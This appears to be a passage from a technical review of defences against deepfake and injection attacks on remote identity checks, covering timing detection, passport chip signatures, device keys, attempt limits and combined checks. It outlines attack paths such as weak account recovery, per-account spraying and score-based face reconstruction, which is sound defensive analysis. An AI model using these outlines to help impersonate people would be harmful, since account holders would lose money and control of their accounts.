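Responses were also slower in attacks, with medians of 4.0 and 3.6 seconds for the two tools, compared with 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions. Response time alone separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUROC of 0.732, which is useful but far too weak to decide a login. Neither tool is a diffusion model. A diffusion model that needs many denoising steps per frame would probably respond more slowly, but one that needs only a few would be harder to detect by its delay.

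Some proposed defences rely entirely on measuring delay. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) combines random movement with random changes in brightness and measures how the eyes respond. A recorded video does not follow the new pattern, and a live fake follows it late. The penalty for lateness grows with the square of the extra delay, so a generator that halves this delay reduces the penalty to a quarter. Faster computers would therefore weaken this defence quickly. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) instead looks for natural eye movements in conversation, on the hypothesis that deepfakes cannot mimic them.

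### Passport chips and device keys

The chip in a passport stores the owner's portrait and other data in files, along with a digital signature from the issuing country. The signature covers a hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if the file changes. If someone replaces the portrait with a generated one, the hash no longer matches, and nobody can sign a new one without the country's private key.

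Generating a perfect face does not help an attacker forge a digital signature, and neither, in practice, does having old signatures. The signature check is exact, so a nearly correct forgery fails like any other, whereas a face matcher must accept images that are only similar to the enrolled one.

The signature on a passport chip proves that a country issued the data, but a copied chip carries the same valid signature. Many passport chips therefore hold their own private key, which they use to answer a challenge without revealing it, but this protection is optional. Inspection software must also check the signatures, and a researcher showed in 2008 that some systems did not. If an applicant supplied a morphed photo, the country has signed it. In a remote check, the chip does not show who is holding the passport, so the selfie still has to pass the matcher, PAD and IAD.

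A key stored on the customer's phone lets the server check that a login comes from that registered phone. The server sends a fresh random number, the phone signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature. The face or fingerprint only unlocks the key, so an impostor needs the phone as well as a convincing face. *DROIDCCT* (2026), a very large measurement of Android key storage, could examine only public keys, signatures and encrypted data, because Android does not let apps extract private keys.

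The same idea works for telephone calls. In *CallShield* (2026), the caller's device computes a code from a shared secret and a fresh 64-bit random number, then hides the code in the audio. A recorded code fits a new call only if the same number comes up again, a chance of about 1 in 18 billion billion. A caller with a cloned voice but not the secret fails the check, however natural the voice sounds.

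Keys do not help at enrolment, when the customer has no registered device. All 144 loan and account applications in the Hong Kong police case were enrolments of this kind. Similarly, when a customer loses a phone, the service has to identify them another way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Biometric Authentication is Easier to Fake Than You Think*, which promotes a vendor's product, lists account recovery, service desks and new-user sign-up as the points where attackers impersonate people.

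A weak recovery route undermines a strong login. If an attacker can try either route, with chances of success p₁ and p₂ that are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If a login key is practically unbreakable but the selfie check for users who have lost their phones accepts 2% of fakes, an attacker can use the selfie check instead, with a 2% chance of success, so the key adds almost no protection.

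Infosecurity Magazine describes GoldPickaxe, malware disguised as government apps in Thailand and Vietnam that persuaded victims to scan their faces. The criminals made deepfakes from the scans and used them to get into bank accounts. A bank that required a cryptographic signature from the customer's registered phone could have blocked logins from any other phone, unless a face scan was enough to register a new one.

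NIST lists enrolment checks that do not involve a picture. A service can look at whether the phone number recently moved to a new user or device, how long the phone or email account has existed, and whether the postal address is a virtual post box. These checks also flag some genuine customers, such as people who have just moved or changed their number, so they are better suited to prompting further review than to outright rejection.

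### What limits on attempts gain

The limits NIST requires on failed attempts protect much better against strangers than against good fakes. The table shows the chance that at least one of several independent attempts succeeds, including for 1,000 attempts and for samples that pass far more often than a stranger's face.

| Chance per try | One try | Five tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (a stranger, at NIST's FMR) | 0.01% | 0.05% | 9.5% |
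| 30% | 30% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A limit of five attempts reduces a stranger's chance of being accepted from 9.5% to 0.05%. It does little against the best faces reconstructed from stolen templates, which match about 90% of the time, so even a limit of one attempt leaves about a 90% chance of acceptance.

The limit on attempts also applies to each account separately, so an attacker who tries a stranger's face once on each of 100,000 accounts would expect about ten false matches at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, without triggering a lockout. NIST requires a biometric login to also involve the user's device, which prevents this attack because the attacker would need all 100,000 users' devices.

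Limits on the number of queries are much more effective against attacks that learn from the system's answers. Razzhigaev and colleagues' attack needs around 40,000 similarity scores per face, which would take about 22 years to collect at five a day. Hiding the scores also helps, because a yes or no reveals at most one bit per query, compared with up to 13.3 bits for a score with 10,000 possible values. Neither measure helps once the attacker has a private copy of the software.

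Strict limits on attempts can lock out genuine users. One PAD product rejected 66% of genuine attempts in dim light. At that rate, a user would fail five independent tries in a row about 13% of the time. The lockout rate would probably be higher in practice, because failures tend to come together when the lighting and phone are the same for every try.

### Combining checks

When a sample must pass two checks, the chance that it passes both depends on whether the checks fail for the same reasons. If they pass a fake with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, the chance of passing both is

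p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two checks that each pass 10% of fakes will together pass 1% if they are independent. Together they pass 5.5% if their correlation is 0.5, and 10% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the second check adds nothing.

Genuine users also have to pass both checks. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues argue for running the virtual-camera check at its loose setting and leaving the remaining fakes to other layers. Suppose a service followed it with Firc and colleagues' system, both kept their measured error rates, and their errors were independent. The service would let through about 0.3% of the attacks but reject 24% of genuine sessions. It would need better components or an easy way for rejected users to prove their identity, such as reading the passport chip.

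The experiments support combining signals of different kinds. In Firc and colleagues' study, covering the face made tool B's fakes harder to spot, but this type of action gave the best timing signal, with an AUROC of 0.800 across both tools. The study did not measure how much a combined score would improve detection. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of a face check with a gesture check also supports combining signals.

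Motion recorded during a selfie is another possible signal. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* tested this with 30 people and one model of phone, using 35 recordings as stand-ins for attacks. The best model accepted 32% of these while rejecting 2.4% of genuine users. It caught all six recordings made with the phone on a table or mount, which implies that it accepted about 39% of the other 29. Most of those were genuine recordings with the moment of capture shifted, and the rest came from a phone held in front of another screen. Motion also identified people with an equal error rate of 1.07%, but only within one session on the same phone. The study did not combine motion with a face check.

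They also exclude the most serious case, an attacker who replaces a phone's camera feed but leaves its true motion data alone. The motion looks right because the attacker really is holding the phone. More generally, whoever controls the phone may control the camera feed, the motion sensors and the app's integrity checks, so these tend to fail together. A passport chip's signature, a key held on a separate device and a phone company's record of a recent number transfer do not depend on that phone's software, so they add more protection than another signal collected by the same app.
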